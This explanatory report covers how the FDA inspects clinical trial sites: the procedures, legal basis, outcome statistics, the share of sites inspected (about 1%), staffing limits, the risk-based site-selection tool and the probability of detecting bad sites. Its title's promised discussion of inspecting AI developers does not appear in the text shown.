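# Announced and unannounced inspections of clinical trial sites: how few are inspected, how much warning they get, and what this implies for inspecting AI developers

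## What happens when the FDA inspects a clinical trial site?

A clinical trial tests a drug, vaccine or medical device on human participants. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Most of the evidence comes from trials that the company itself started and paid for, and FDA reviewers work mainly from the data in its application. The FDA also inspects a small share of the trial sites, which are the hospitals, clinics and research centres where a trial took place. An inspector compares the data in the application with the original patient records and checks how the site ran the trial.

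These visits are part of the FDA's bioresearch monitoring programme, or BIMO. The programme dates from 1977, according to *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), a set of instructions for FDA staff. It aims to protect research participants, verify the data that companies submit, and check compliance with the regulations.

### Who runs a trial, and how the data travel

The sponsor, usually a drug or device company, starts the trial, takes responsibility for it and submits the results. It can transfer some of its duties in writing to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others. In drug trials, that firm then answers to the FDA for the duties it took on, and the sponsor keeps any duty the contract leaves out. Either company may employ monitors to oversee progress at the sites.

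At each site a clinical investigator, normally a doctor, leads the team that treats and observes the participants. The investigator must follow the protocol, which is the trial's written plan, and keep adequate records. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve the protocol and the consent form before the site uses them, and it continues to review the study afterwards. Some doctors start and conduct a trial themselves. The FDA calls them sponsor-investigators and holds them to the duties of both sponsors and investigators.

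When a trial participant has a blood test, the laboratory's printout and the nurse's note in the participant's chart are source records. Site staff copy the result into a case report form, which Nova Southeastern University's *Essential Documents for a Clinical Trial* (2024) defines as the document for recording everything the protocol requires the site to report to the sponsor about each participant. The sponsor or its contractor collects the forms from all the sites, analyses them and puts the results into the marketing application, so the FDA reviewer who reads it is several steps removed from the participant.

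An inspector can compare the application with the chart to find copying errors and numbers that somebody changed to look better when transferring them. The comparison alone will not reveal an entry that somebody invented in the chart itself, because the later copies will all agree with it.

### The legal authority

The FDA's power to inspect comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In December 2022 Congress added a paragraph on research, section 704(a)(5), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. It allows the agency to enter facilities to check that studies are accurate and reliable, and to inspect all records of how a study was conducted and analysed and how its participants were protected. It applies to sponsors, their contractors, ethics boards and anyone else who conducts such a study. A hospital that conducts a study can therefore be inspected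 even if it has no application of its own before the agency.

Under the most detailed provision, which covers computers, an inspected party must let the FDA copy its records and access any electronic system it uses to hold, process, analyse or transfer them. Inspectors may also examine the equipment and written procedures behind the records. Access to the system matters because a printout shows only the current values, whereas the audit trail can show who changed an entry and when. *FDA declines to clarify on-site access restrictions in BiMo final* (McCarty, 2025) reports that the device makers' trade association asked the FDA to allow for the hazards of electronic access during remote audits, but the agency's final guidance did not do so.

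Inspections must take place at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, and existing trade secret protections still apply. Congress also wrote that the paragraph clarifies the FDA's authority and should not be read to imply that the agency lacked it before. The FDA had been inspecting trial sites for decades, and its regulations already required clinical investigators to let it see and copy their records.

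### One inspection, step by step

The FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) describes three occasions for a BIMO inspection:

- The agency is reviewing a particular application and wants to check the data behind it.
- An establishment with continuing work, such as an animal laboratory or an ethics board, is due for a periodic check.
- A complaint, or a report that the rules require, points to a possible violation or a danger to participants.

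For trial sites, the first and last of these seem to matter most. *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections* (Coquia, 2023), a training talk by an FDA physician, divides site inspections into routine ones, which include those supporting the review of marketing applications, and for-cause ones, which follow up a suspected violation. An inspection supporting an application generally happens after the site has collected the data, so it can keep bad data out of the decision on the drug but usually comes too late to help the participants.

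**Assignment.** The visit begins at one of the FDA's product centres, the divisions responsible for drugs, biological products, devices and so on. The centre issues an assignment to the field staff, with the protocol, tables of submitted data and any specific worries. It may add a sampling plan. The FDA's *Part II*, from an older version of the instructions for site inspections, explains that such a plan sets a minimum number of participants' records to read, high enough to give a good chance of finding any problem at the site. An inspector may therefore leave without having opened every chart. (FDA documents call inspectors "investigators", which invites confusion with the clinical investigators whom they inspect.)

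The inspector usually telephones the site before visiting. According to *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness* (Anantha, 2024), a talk from the FDA's drug compliance office, the inspector and the site use the call to settle which protocols the inspection will cover, where the site keeps its records, how to get into its computer systems, how long the visit will last, and who needs to be there.

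On arrival, the inspector shows credentials and, except at sites abroad, hands over a notice of inspection (Form FDA 482). A specialist from the product centre sometimes comes along. At the opening meeting, the inspector explains the scope of the visit, including how many studies and participants it will cover.

**Interviews and tour.** According to Coquia, the inspector usually asks how the sponsor chose the investigator, how the site recruited participants, and whether there were any serious adverse events (harmful medical events during the trial) or departures from the protocol. The inspector also asks for a list of the investigator's other studies and tours the examination rooms, the laboratory and the storage area for the experimental product.

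**Comparing records** is the core of the inspection, and FDA staff call it source data verification. The inspector checks the data that the sponsor submitted against the originals at the site, concentrating on the trial's main outcome measure, adverse events, departures from the protocol and laboratory results. An information sheet from the FDA (2010), which the agency withdrew in December 2025 when newer guidance replaced it, says that an inspector may read medical records from before the trial to see whether the participant had the disease under study or was taking a medicine that the protocol prohibited. Records from after the trial can show whether the site followed the participant up and reported every adverse event. The inspector also checks consent forms, the ethics board's letters and the stock records of the drug.

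**Written observations.** Inspectors should talk to the site about problems as they come up, daily if possible. At the closing meeting, the inspector goes through the findings and issues a Form FDA 483 if any are objectionable. The form lists that inspector's observations of possible deviations. The product centre later decides whether each is a violation and, if so, what it means for the data and the participants' safety.

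The site isn't legally required to answer a Form 483, but it has good reason to, because the FDA will generally consider a written reply before taking further action if it arrives within 15 business days of the end of the inspection. The agency wants the site to address each observation separately, say whether it agrees, and describe its corrections, with dates, supporting documents and a way to verify that they work.

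**Classification.** The inspector writes a full report and sends it to the centre with copies of the evidence. The centre then places the inspection in one of three classes, which the FDA publishes:

- *No action indicated*: there was nothing objectionable, or nothing significant enough to justify further action.
- *Voluntary action indicated*: there were objectionable conditions, but they fall short of the threshold for regulatory action.
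- *Official action indicated*: there were objectionable conditions and the centre recommends regulatory action.

Anantha uses "objectionable conditions" to mean an unreasonable and significant risk of injury to participants, harm to their rights or welfare, or damage to the reliability of the data. In one of her two examples of the most serious class, a site gave children about ten times the protocol's maximum daily dose. The investigator quickly confirmed that no child had suffered an adverse event, reduced the doses, and pointed out that the sponsor had not supplied an electronic dose calculator. The FDA still sent a warning letter and found the promised new procedures too vague to judge.

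The other case involved a trial that measured its drug's effect by the change in a depression score. The person scoring the participants was not supposed to see safety data that might reveal who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. At this site, the scorer knew some participants' blood pressure and heart rate and had carried out a physical examination. There is no mention of an injury, but nobody could fully trust the site's figures for the trial's main result.

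After an official action verdict, the centre may send a letter, such as a warning letter, or begin proceedings to disqualify the investigator. A disqualified investigator can no longer receive experimental products, and so cannot run trials of them. The centre also passes the inspection results to the staff reviewing the marketing application, who can ask the sponsor for further analyses. The FDA sometimes rejects a site's data altogether.

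### What inspectors usually find

Most site inspections end without any call for action. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* give these results for clinical investigators, at home and abroad:

| Fiscal year | Inspections classified | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 429 | 110 | 5 |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 | 82 | 5 |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 | 87 | 9 |
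| 2023 | 681 | 536 | 136 | 9 |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 |

In fiscal 2024, about 79% of the classified inspections led to no action, 18% to voluntary action and 2.5% to official action. The FDA counts an inspection in the year the centre settled its classification, not the year of the visit, so some of the 609 visits may have taken place in the previous year, and some visits made during fiscal 2024 are missing. Official action classifications rose from five in 2020 to fifteen in 2024, but I think these numbers are too small to show much of a trend.

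A separate FDA analysis, *FY 2024 CI 483 Observation Trends*, reports 692 inspections of clinical investigators, of which 156 (23%) ended with written observations on a Form 483. This total is larger than 609, probably because it counts visits rather than classifications, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

The observations are mostly about departures from the protocol and poor records. Sites missed tests or performed them wrongly, enrolled people who did not meet the entry criteria, obtained consent late, reported adverse events late or not at all, and could not account for all of the experimental product. Warning letters, which the FDA sends for more serious violations, show much the same pattern. *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, by the lawyers Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio, reviews 42 letters that the FDA sent to sponsors and investigators from fiscal 2019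 through 2024. Of these, 25 cited failure to follow the protocol, and 13 cited researchers who had begun a drug study without first filing the application that the FDA requires. Much of this looks like carelessness or misunderstanding. The paper mentions staff who did not know the protocol well, and doctors who were eager to get a new drug to patients who did not qualify for it.

Some trial sites fabricate data. In March 2021 a court sentenced a doctor to 63 months in prison, and the director of the trial site to 30 months, over invented data in a children's asthma trial. Weinman and colleagues also cite a Justice Department official who said prosecutors may investigate a site even where the FDA's inspection ended in no action or voluntary action. A clean classification means the inspector and the centre saw nothing that called for action in the records they examined. It is weaker evidence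 that the site was honest, and no evidence about sites the FDA did not inspect.

### Trial sites and factories

The FDA runs trial-site inspections separately from manufacturing inspections, and its *Investigations Operations Manual 2026* (2026) has separate subchapters for bioresearch monitoring and drug inspections. A trial-site inspection examines whether a hospital or clinic followed the protocol, protected its participants and reported its data correctly. A manufacturing inspection examines a factory's equipment, materials, containers and controls, and whether its products are adulterated or misbranded. The legal basis for manufacturing inspections is section 704(a)(1), not the 2022 paragraph on research. The two types are often confused, understandably, because inspectors use Forms 482 and 483 for both and the agency applies the same three classifications. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere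 in Time* reports that 93% of the sites in the drug centre's catalogue had no action or voluntary action as their latest result, but those sites make drugs, so the figure doesn't measure how trials are conducted. The FDA's pilots of unannounced inspections in India and China also covered drug factories, not trial sites.

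## What share of trial sites does the FDA inspect?

The FDA inspects about one trial site in a hundred. The figure comes from two studies by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The first covers fiscal 2000 to 2005, and the second products that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. No audit since 2010 has estimated the share, so the best available number is more than sixteen years old. In the main trials of a prominent new product, the share can be several times higher.

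### The estimate of 1%

To calculate the share, auditors need the number of inspections and the number of sites. Counting the inspections was laborious because each FDA product centre kept its own databases with its own categories. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in September 2007, reports that over the six years the centres recorded 2,856 inspections that included a visit to a trial site. The yearly figures add up to 2,855, the number the auditors used in their calculation. The drug centre accounted for 1,342 of these, the device centre for 896 and the biological products centre for 617.

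The FDA had no list of the trials it regulated, so the auditors had to estimate the number of sites. In those years, the centres received 15,268 applications to begin testing a new drug, biological product or device in people. The auditors drew a random sample of 150 trials from a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health. After they dropped duplicates, terminated trials and trials with no sites listed, 107 remained, with an average of 23 sites each. Multiplying 15,268 by 23 gives about 350,000 sites, and 2,855 inspections are 0.8% of that.

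The average of 23 sites per trial had a margin of error of 8 either way, which puts the share between 0.6% and 1.25%. That range accounts only for sampling error. The registry was a poor match for the FDA's caseload. Sponsors only had to list trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and device studies were mostly missing, although devices made up almost a third of the inspections. The calculation also treats each application as one trial, but a sponsor can run several trials under one application, which would mean more sites and a lower share. On the other hand, early trials often have only one or two sites. If they were scarcer in the registry than in the FDA's files, 23 is too high and the estimated share is too low. It seems safest to treat the 1% as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

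This share also covers the whole six years rather than a single year. If the FDA had picked sites at random, a site that opened in this period would have had about a 1% chance of ever being inspected.

Most inspections took place after the trial had ended. The HHS Office of Inspector General classified 75% of BIMO inspections in the period as surveillance, which mostly meant checking data that a sponsor had submitted from a completed trial. The other 25% were follow-ups to complaints and earlier problems, or inspections of trials that a centre considered risky. If only that 25% took place while trials were in progress, the FDA inspected about 0.2% of sites while participants were still being treated. This is a rough guess, since none of the databases recorded whether an inspected trial was still running.

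The pattern has lasted. In *Clinical Research* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 77% of the FDA's inspections of clinical research on drugs between fiscal 2012 and March 2023 supported the review of a marketing application. (GAO keeps the word "surveillance" for routine checks, mainly of ethics boards, so the two audits' categories do not line up.)

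### What the inspector general recommended, and what followed

In the 2007 study, the inspector general recommended that the FDA build a database of all clinical trials, create a registry of ethics boards, track inspections in one database across its centres, give inspectors feedback on their reports, and seek legal authority that matched the way sponsors now run trials. The last recommendation was made partly because the FDA could not act against an investigator's colleagues and subordinates, who often treat the participants.

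The FDA agreed with four of the five recommendations and did not address the one on feedback. It pointed out that inspection is only one part of its oversight, and described its review of the protocol before a trial begins as the most important step in protecting participants. It preferred to choose inspections according to risk and would not commit to inspecting a fixed percentage of trials.

This point has some merit, because protocol review covers every trial that needs the FDA's permission and can stop a dangerous design before anyone enrols. But a reviewer can't tell from a protocol whether a clinic will follow it and report real data. The inspector general replied, in effect, that the study was about oversight once a trial is under way.

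Progress since then has been uneven. At about the time the study appeared, Congress passed a law setting up a federal registry of trials and their results, according to *Lawmaker Led Effort to Reform Clinical Trials*, from the office of Edward Markey, who wrote the registry provisions as a member of the House of Representatives. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Hit for Poor Clinical Trial Oversight* reported that the FDA was working on requiring ethics boards to register with the HHS office that oversees federally funded research. The FDA now uses that office's list when it picks boards to inspect. The 2022 amendment on research inspections at least settles that the FDA may inspect an investigator's colleagues.

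The FDA has not carried out the main recommendation. According to GAO, it still has no comprehensive catalogue of the people and organisations that conduct trials, and does not require them to register. FDA officials told the auditors that a catalogue would be a poor use of resources. One FDA database has recorded only some clinical investigators since the 1990s, yet it already lists more than 350,000, many of whom take part in a single study. (The similarity to the 2007 estimate of 350,000 sites is a coincidence.) The officials added that even with a catalogue, they would still find most of their inspection targets in marketing applications.

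That argument is fair if the purpose of inspections is to check applications, but weaker if it is to protect participants. A sponsor that abandons a drug never files a marketing application, so the sites that tested it are unlikely to be inspected unless somebody reports a problem. The FDA's drug centre receives 600 to 800 such reports and complaints a year about research of all kinds, most of them reports that ethics boards have to make. The lack of a list of sites also means that nobody can properly calculate what share the FDA inspects. GAO could not say whether the number of sites had risen or fallen. Drug factories, by contrast, must register (there were about 4,800 in October 2022), and they keep making drugs year after year.

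The single database for tracking inspections also seems to have been inadequate. The FDA's data did not directly identify which inspections had supported a marketing application, so GAO had to infer this from the kind of party inspected.

### Trials abroad

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), the second study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, used finished applications to make up for the missing list of trial sites. The auditors read the files for the drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008, noted every site in the trials that mattered for approval, and compared those sites with the FDA's inspection records. This gave them a count of sites instead of an estimate like the one in the 2007 study.

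The 193 trials in the count had 11,944 sites, and the FDA had inspected 147 of those sites (1.2%). It had inspected 102 of 5,459 sites in the United States (1.9%) and 45 of 6,485 abroad (0.7%).

Sponsors relied heavily on the foreign sites, which made up 54% of all sites and enrolled 78% of all participants. Four in five applications contained some foreign data. A few very large trials of biological products account for much of the 78% figure, including one in Sweden that enrolled almost 83,000 people at 14 sites. For drugs alone, 57% of participants were abroad.

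FDA inspectors went to 20 of the 72 countries where the trials took place. The other 52 countries had 16% of the sites and 21% of the participants. The FDA inspected no sites in Peru for these applications, although Peru had the fourth-largest enrolment, with 13,628 participants.

FDA officials gave the auditors several practical reasons for inspecting so few sites. Inspectors generally had one week for a foreign inspection, including travel, and could not easily extend it if they found a serious problem. They also needed visas and translators. Each inspection, domestic or foreign, cost about $40,000. Sponsors were also spreading trials over more sites with fewer participants at each, so a single inspection covered a shrinking share of a trial's data.

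Records were missing even with this more careful method. The FDA could not find any part of 8 paper applications out of the 129, and it gave the auditors incomplete trial reports for another 21. The agency could also be unaware of early trials run entirely outside the United States, because sponsors don't need its permission for those and may submit the results years later.

The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA require trial data in a standard electronic format, track foreign trials run without its permission, and look for ways to extend its oversight, for example by inspecting in more countries and sharing work with foreign regulators. The FDA agreed with all three recommendations, and there has been progress on the first. Officials told GAO that sponsors of 65 to 85% of original applications for brand-name drugs now send information about their investigators in a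 standard format, although the guidance requiring it was still a draft in early 2024.

The split between domestic and foreign inspections has changed less. In those standardised applications, about two-thirds of the investigators were foreign, but 72% of the drug-related inspections between fiscal 2012 and March 2023 were in the United States. FDA officials explained to GAO that domestic trials show how a drug performs alongside American standards of care, and that domestic inspections make better use of inspectors' time.

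### What to divide by

The best-known recent criticism of the FDA's coverage is based on much higher percentages than these. Demasi (2022), in *BMJ investigation*, restated the figures from her article in the medical journal The BMJ. Before the FDA licensed Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine, inspectors had visited 9 of its 153 trial sites. They had visited 10 of 99 for Moderna's vaccine and 5 of 73 for remdesivir, an antiviral drug. Medical Xpress' *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (2022) reports that the figures came from regulatory documents. The FDA had also received a whistleblower's complaint about three trial sites.

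| What the figure covers | Inspected | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trial sites, fiscal 2000 to 2005 | 2,855 | about 350,000 (estimate) | 0.8% |
| Sites behind products approved in fiscal 2008 | 147 | 11,944 | 1.2% |
| – in the United States | 102 | 5,459 | 1.9% |
| – abroad | 45 | 6,485 | 0.7% |
| Pfizer covid-19 vaccine | 9 | 153 | 5.9% |
| Remdesivir | 5 | 73 | 6.8% |
| Moderna covid-19 vaccine | 10 | 99 | 10.1% |

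The two covid-19 vaccines received a lot of attention by the FDA's usual standards. Demasi's article presented the figures as evidence of weak oversight, and 6% is a small share of the sites behind a vaccine for hundreds of millions of people. But the agency generally inspects only three to five investigators per marketing application, according to GAO, and an application can name dozens or hundreds of them. This practice explains much of the variation in the table. Three to five visits cover 5 to 8% of the sites in an application with 60 sites, and 1 to 2% in an application with 300. Sponsors who spread a trial over more sites therefore lower the share the FDA inspects, even if nobody decides to reduce it.

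The share is much higher when counting applications with at least one inspected site rather than individual sites. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted in 2010 that the FDA inspected at least some sites for almost all original applications, although the law did not require it to. Many of the approvals in the 2010 study were for changes to an existing drug's label, such as adding a new use, and the FDA was much less likely to inspect sites for those.

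The share of participants treated at inspected sites is probably between these extremes. Reviewers told the auditors that the main reason for choosing a site was its large number of participants, so the inspected 1.2% of sites presumably treated more than 1.2% of participants. The auditors could not calculate the share because they could not obtain enrolment for each site.

The relevant figure depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to trust the data behind a particular drug should look at the share of sites, and ideally of participants, covered by inspections in that drug's main trials. For a patient who is thinking of joining a trial and wonders whether an inspector is likely to visit during it, the share of all sites inspected is closer, but it is still too high because most inspections happen after the trial has ended.

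### Inspections per year

Counts of inspections are much more recent than estimates of coverage. Adding up the centres' figures in the FDA metrics for fiscal 2022 gives 701 inspections of clinical investigators in 2017, 904 in 2018 and 777 in 2019. The number fell sharply in the pandemic and has only partly recovered. In fiscal 2024 it was 609, a third below the 2018 level.

GAO's figures also show a large fall. The FDA carried out 537 inspections of drug-related clinical research in fiscal 2022, 45% fewer than at the 2017 peak, according to Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024). These figures cover only drugs, but include inspections of ethics boards, sponsors and studies comparing generic drugs with their originals. The FDA warns on its *BIMO Inspection Metrics* page that the counts there may differ from other FDA data because of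 how its centres compile them. FDA officials told GAO that the number of marketing applications had not changed, so the agency was making fewer visits per application.

*FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises sponsors, describes a rebound across the whole BIMO programme, from about 650 inspections in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 2024. It again counts more than 1,000 in the part of fiscal 2025 it covers. But much of the rebound came from inspections that were not of trial sites. Of the 1,076 inspections in the FDA total for 2024, 137 were of studies that measure how the body absorbs a drug, 99 were of sponsors and their contractors, and 77 checked how companies report side effects of drugs already on sale. We cannot tell from the 2025 total how many trial sites the FDA visited.

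Video calls and requests for documents have not made up for the shortfall in inspections of trial sites. The FDA carried out 35 remote assessments of clinical investigators in fiscal 2021, two in 2023 and none in 2024. Several inspectors told GAO that remote work could take as long as a visit, and some said the wait for a requested document gave the site time to edit it or write a new one.

This evidence allows only a rough guess at the share of sites inspected today. The FDA made an average of 476 site visits a year in fiscal 2000 to 2005 and classified 609 inspections of clinical investigators in 2024. The share is still around 1% if about as many sites open each year as in the earlier period, and lower if more do, as the growth of large international trials would suggest.

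### Money and inspectors

Raising the share to 10% would require the FDA to inspect about 5,800 sites a year, nearly ten times the number of inspections in 2024. This figure uses the 2007 estimate that about 58,000 new trial sites opened each year. At the 2008 cost of $40,000 a visit, the inspections would cost roughly $230 million a year.

Experts disagree about whether the FDA could afford more inspections. In SciTechDaily's account of the BMJ investigation, one expert argued that the agency needs more money and staff, and that it should at least inspect sites that have drawn complaints. Another replied that the FDA had a budget of $6.1 billion in 2021, about half of it discretionary, and could have hired contractors or retired inspectors. On these numbers, inspecting 10% of sites would cost about 4% of the whole budget, which is a lot for one programme but not absurd.

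Staffing looks like the tighter limit. The FDA had about 100 BIMO inspectors when GAO did its audit, and to make 5,800 visits, each would have to do more than one a week on top of their other inspections. The workforce shrank by 20% between fiscal 2018 and 2022, and Government Executive reports that about 13% of inspectors left each year, often for better-paid industry jobs with less travel. New recruits can take up to a year to learn to inspect alone. Hiring improved in 2023, but FDA officials said they needed twice as many inspectors just to meet existing demand.

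GAO recommended that the FDA find out which of its efforts to recruit and keep inspectors, such as higher pay and help with student loans, are working. The FDA agreed, but in July 2025 it told GAO that it could not give a detailed update while it and HHS were reviewing broader policy. GAO has left the recommendation open. In *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (2026), two senior officials, Miller and Zeta, wrote that the agency was managing "finite inspectional resources" while the number of facilities it regulates grew. They described plans for faster training and better career paths but gave no figure for BIMO staff.

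### Ethics boards and foreign regulators

The FDA could in principle reach more trials without visiting more sites, for example by inspecting ethics boards. A single board may oversee many trials, and an inspector can see from its files how it handled all of them, though even a thorough inspection reveals little about whether a clinic recorded its blood tests honestly. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated in 2007 that the FDA inspected about 6% of boards a year, an average of 214 inspections. The number has since dropped, to 86 in fiscal 2024. In a January 2023 audit, GAO found that the FDA inspects relatively few boards and had never assessed whether it was inspecting enough. The FDA's instructions call for inspecting each board every one or five years, depending on the last result, but the agency was not tracking whether it did so. It has begun a pilot of remote assessments for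 boards, which suit boards better than trial sites because the inspector mostly needs a standard set of documents.

The FDA can also use inspections by foreign regulators. It has confidentiality agreements with its counterparts in Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and has formally exchanged information about trials with foreign regulators since 2009. In 2022 it received only 20 documents, relating to 11 marketing applications, and sent 76, relating to 52. FDA officials told GAO that they could use foreign inspection reports when reviewing an application. But they said they could not accept a foreign trial inspection in place of their own, as they can for some drug factories, because each country inspects trials against different rules. Foreign inspections therefore do not count towards the 1%.

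### One-day assessments

In April 2026 the FDA began piloting shorter, one-day assessments, which it describes as focused screenings that let it look at more facilities with the same staff (FDA, 2026). The pilot covers food, biological products, medical products and clinical research. By late April inspectors had completed about 46 assessments across these areas, and most ended with no action indicated. The FDA did not say how many were at trial sites.

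Inspectors can extend a visit if they find something significant, and some of the first 46 visits ran over. The assessments supplement standard inspections and do not apply to higher-risk or more complex facilities. The high proportion of clean results is therefore unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about how well a one-day visit detects problems. The FDA planned to measure how long the visits took, how often inspectors extended them and how useful the findings were. The pilot was due to run until the end of fiscal 2026, in September.

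Inspecting more sites for less time each looks less attractive for clinical trials than it might for food warehouses, because checking patient charts is slow and an inspector can open only a few in a day. The gain in coverage would also be modest. Even if the FDA replaced every week-long inspection with five one-day visits and lost no time to travel, it would reach about 5% of sites instead of 1%.

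## How are sites chosen, and what can a small sample detect?

For each application to market a new brand-name drug, FDA staff rank the trial sites with a scoring tool and choose a few to inspect, generally three to five. If they instead chose at random from a hundred sites, a handful of which were bad, they would usually miss all the bad ones. Good targeting could improve the odds a lot, but the published evidence does not show whether the FDA's tool targets well.

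### The data that sponsors submit

Staff have to choose sites quickly because the FDA aims to finish reviewing a standard application, including any inspections, within ten months of filing, or six months for a priority one. Officials told GAO that reviewers used to spend so long searching applications for site names that the agency failed to complete inspections in time. The drug centre now asks for the information in a standard electronic format, described in the FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024). The format becomes mandatory in December 2026.

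Sponsors send a list of every site in the trials that matter most for approval, together with listings of individual participants' data, which the inspectors take with them. They also send a dataset that summarises each site, and this is what the scoring tool uses. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2024) defines its 41 variables. Many are just names and addresses, but the rest give a fairly detailed picture of the site:

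- how many people it screened and treated, and how many dropped out
- the result on the trial's main outcome measure, for each treatment group
- the number of deaths and of serious and non-serious adverse events
- the number of departures from the protocol, with the important ones counted separately
- whether the investigators' disclosed financial interests add up to $25,000 or more

A reviewer can spot some oddities from these numbers alone. For example, if a site reports no adverse events among dozens of seriously ill participants, its staff may have failed to record them.

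The dataset also leaves out early trials, and because it comes from the sponsor, it can't reveal a problem that the sponsor has overlooked or concealed. The requirement applies only to products that the drug centre reviews, although the FDA has drafted a matching requirement for its biological products centre, which handles vaccines.

### The scoring tool

The FDA began piloting its Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool in 2010. *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection* (Hein, Rantou and Schuette, 2019) describes how the agency built it. Experts from several FDA offices named 21 attributes that might predict an inspection's result and ranked them by importance. The tool turns each attribute into a risk value, weights it, and combines the results into a total score for the site.

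The number of attributes had grown to 23 by the time of GAO's audit. They include enrolment, the drug's apparent effect at the site, severe adverse events, deaths and complaints. At an industry forum covered by Applied Clinical Trials, FDA adviser Jean Mulinde mentioned several others, including irregular data, the site's inspection history and the investigator's experience.

Some of these factors, such as high enrolment, have little to do with misconduct, but an error at a site with many patients does more damage to the trial's result. The score therefore seems to combine the chance of a problem with its consequences. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the decision on the drug, but inspectors may then pass over a small, suspicious clinic in favour of a large, ordinary hospital. Other factors are ambiguous, since a long list of protocol departures may come from a careless site or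 from one that is unusually honest about its mistakes.

Investigators' financial interests may often play no part in choosing sites, because the data are missing. Hein and colleagues found that in some studies this information was missing for almost every site. The current format also lets sponsors enter "unknown" when they could not get the information from the investigator.

The tool only ranks sites against others in the same application. It has no fixed score above which a site is inspected, and FDA staff make the final choice.

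### Does the tool pick bad sites?

Hein and colleagues also compared the tool with two other methods, using five applications from 2013 to 2018 that averaged 304 sites each. One was software from the Belgian company CluePoints for finding sites whose data differ from those of the other sites. The other was a set of five data-mining models that FDA researchers had trained on the results of past inspections.

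These methods mostly disagreed about which sites were bad, which suggests that they weren't all good at identifying them. The correlation between the tool's risk scores and the CluePoints results averaged −0.21. A negative correlation is expected, because CluePoints gives unusual sites a low value and the tool gives them a high one, but the paper's abstract leaves out the sign. The data-mining models from 2016 and 2017 agreed with each other on only 59 to 65% of sites, which is poor when there are just two possible answers.

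The researchers compared the predictions with what inspectors had found. The 2017 models seemed to catch the most problems but raised many false alarms, while CluePoints raised the fewest false alarms but missed more problems. The FDA's tool fell in between. There were too few inspections for a statistical test, and the comparison did not show which method was most accurate. It may also have favoured the FDA's tool, because the agency had used that tool to select sites in three of the five applications, and nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the sites they did not visit.

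This gap in the data affects any model trained on inspections. *Harnessing the Power of Quality Assurance Data* describes a model that the drug company Roche built from its own audits and inspections, and acknowledges that such a model leaves out risks that auditors had not regularly detected before. If inspectors tend to miss invented patients, a model trained on their findings won't learn to detect them.

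*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (2025), by FDA staff members McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, covers a larger set of 2,836 inspections that supported drug applications between 2017 and 2023, most of them at trial sites. Only nine (0.3%) ended with an official action verdict. Most such verdicts came from for-cause inspections instead.

This figure may be low because serious problems are rare in major trials, because the tool sends inspectors to the wrong sites, or because inspectors overlook problems. Part of the reason is that the drug centre often downgrades inspectors' recommendations. Inspectors recommended official action 26 times, and the centre downgraded 18 of those cases. Some inspectors told GAO that they found such decisions frustrating, but the centre's staff know more about the trial and have to judge whether a violation put participants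 or the data at risk.

A better test would compare the results of inspecting randomly chosen sites with the results from sites the tool chose. Neither Hein and colleagues nor McGuire and colleagues had such a comparison group. The test would have to rely on the more common voluntary action verdicts, because at a rate of 0.3% the FDA would need more than 300 visits to expect one official action verdict.

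### The chance of catching a bad site

Random selection is a useful baseline because the odds are easy to calculate. Suppose an application has N sites, K of them are bad, and the FDA inspects n at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of different groups of n sites that one can choose from N. Of these groups, C(N − K, n) contain no bad site. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad site, so the chance of including at least one is:

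1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a trial has 100 sites, 5 of them bad, and inspectors visit 3 sites at random. The first visit misses the bad sites with probability 95/100. If it does, the second misses them with probability 94/99, and if both do, the third misses them with probability 93/98. Multiplying the three gives 0.856, so the chance of reaching at least one bad site is about 14%.

The second example is Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine, which was tested at 153 trial sites. The FDA inspected 9 of them before licensing the vaccine. If 3 of the 153 sites had been bad and the FDA had chosen sites at random, it would have had about a 17% chance of inspecting at least one bad site.

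Both results assume that an inspector who visits a bad site always finds the problem. If the detection rate is d and visits are independent, an inspector who visits x bad sites misses the problem at all of them with probability (1 − d)^x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the overall chance of missing the problem. When the sample is unlikely to include more than one bad site, multiplying the original result by d is accurate enough. A detection rate of 50% therefore cuts the 14% to about 7%.

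Targeting can raise the chance of inspecting a bad site. Suppose a tool narrows the 100 sites to a shortlist of 20, and the FDA inspects 3 of those at random. If 3 of the 5 bad sites are on the shortlist, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 40%.

| Sites inspected | Chance of a catch if inspectors always find the problem | If they find it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 at random, 5 bad | 14% | 7% |
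| 9 of 153 at random, 3 bad | 17% | 9% |
| 3 from a shortlist of 20 with 3 bad sites | 40% | 21% |
| 3 from a shortlist of 20 with all 5 bad sites | 60% | 34% |

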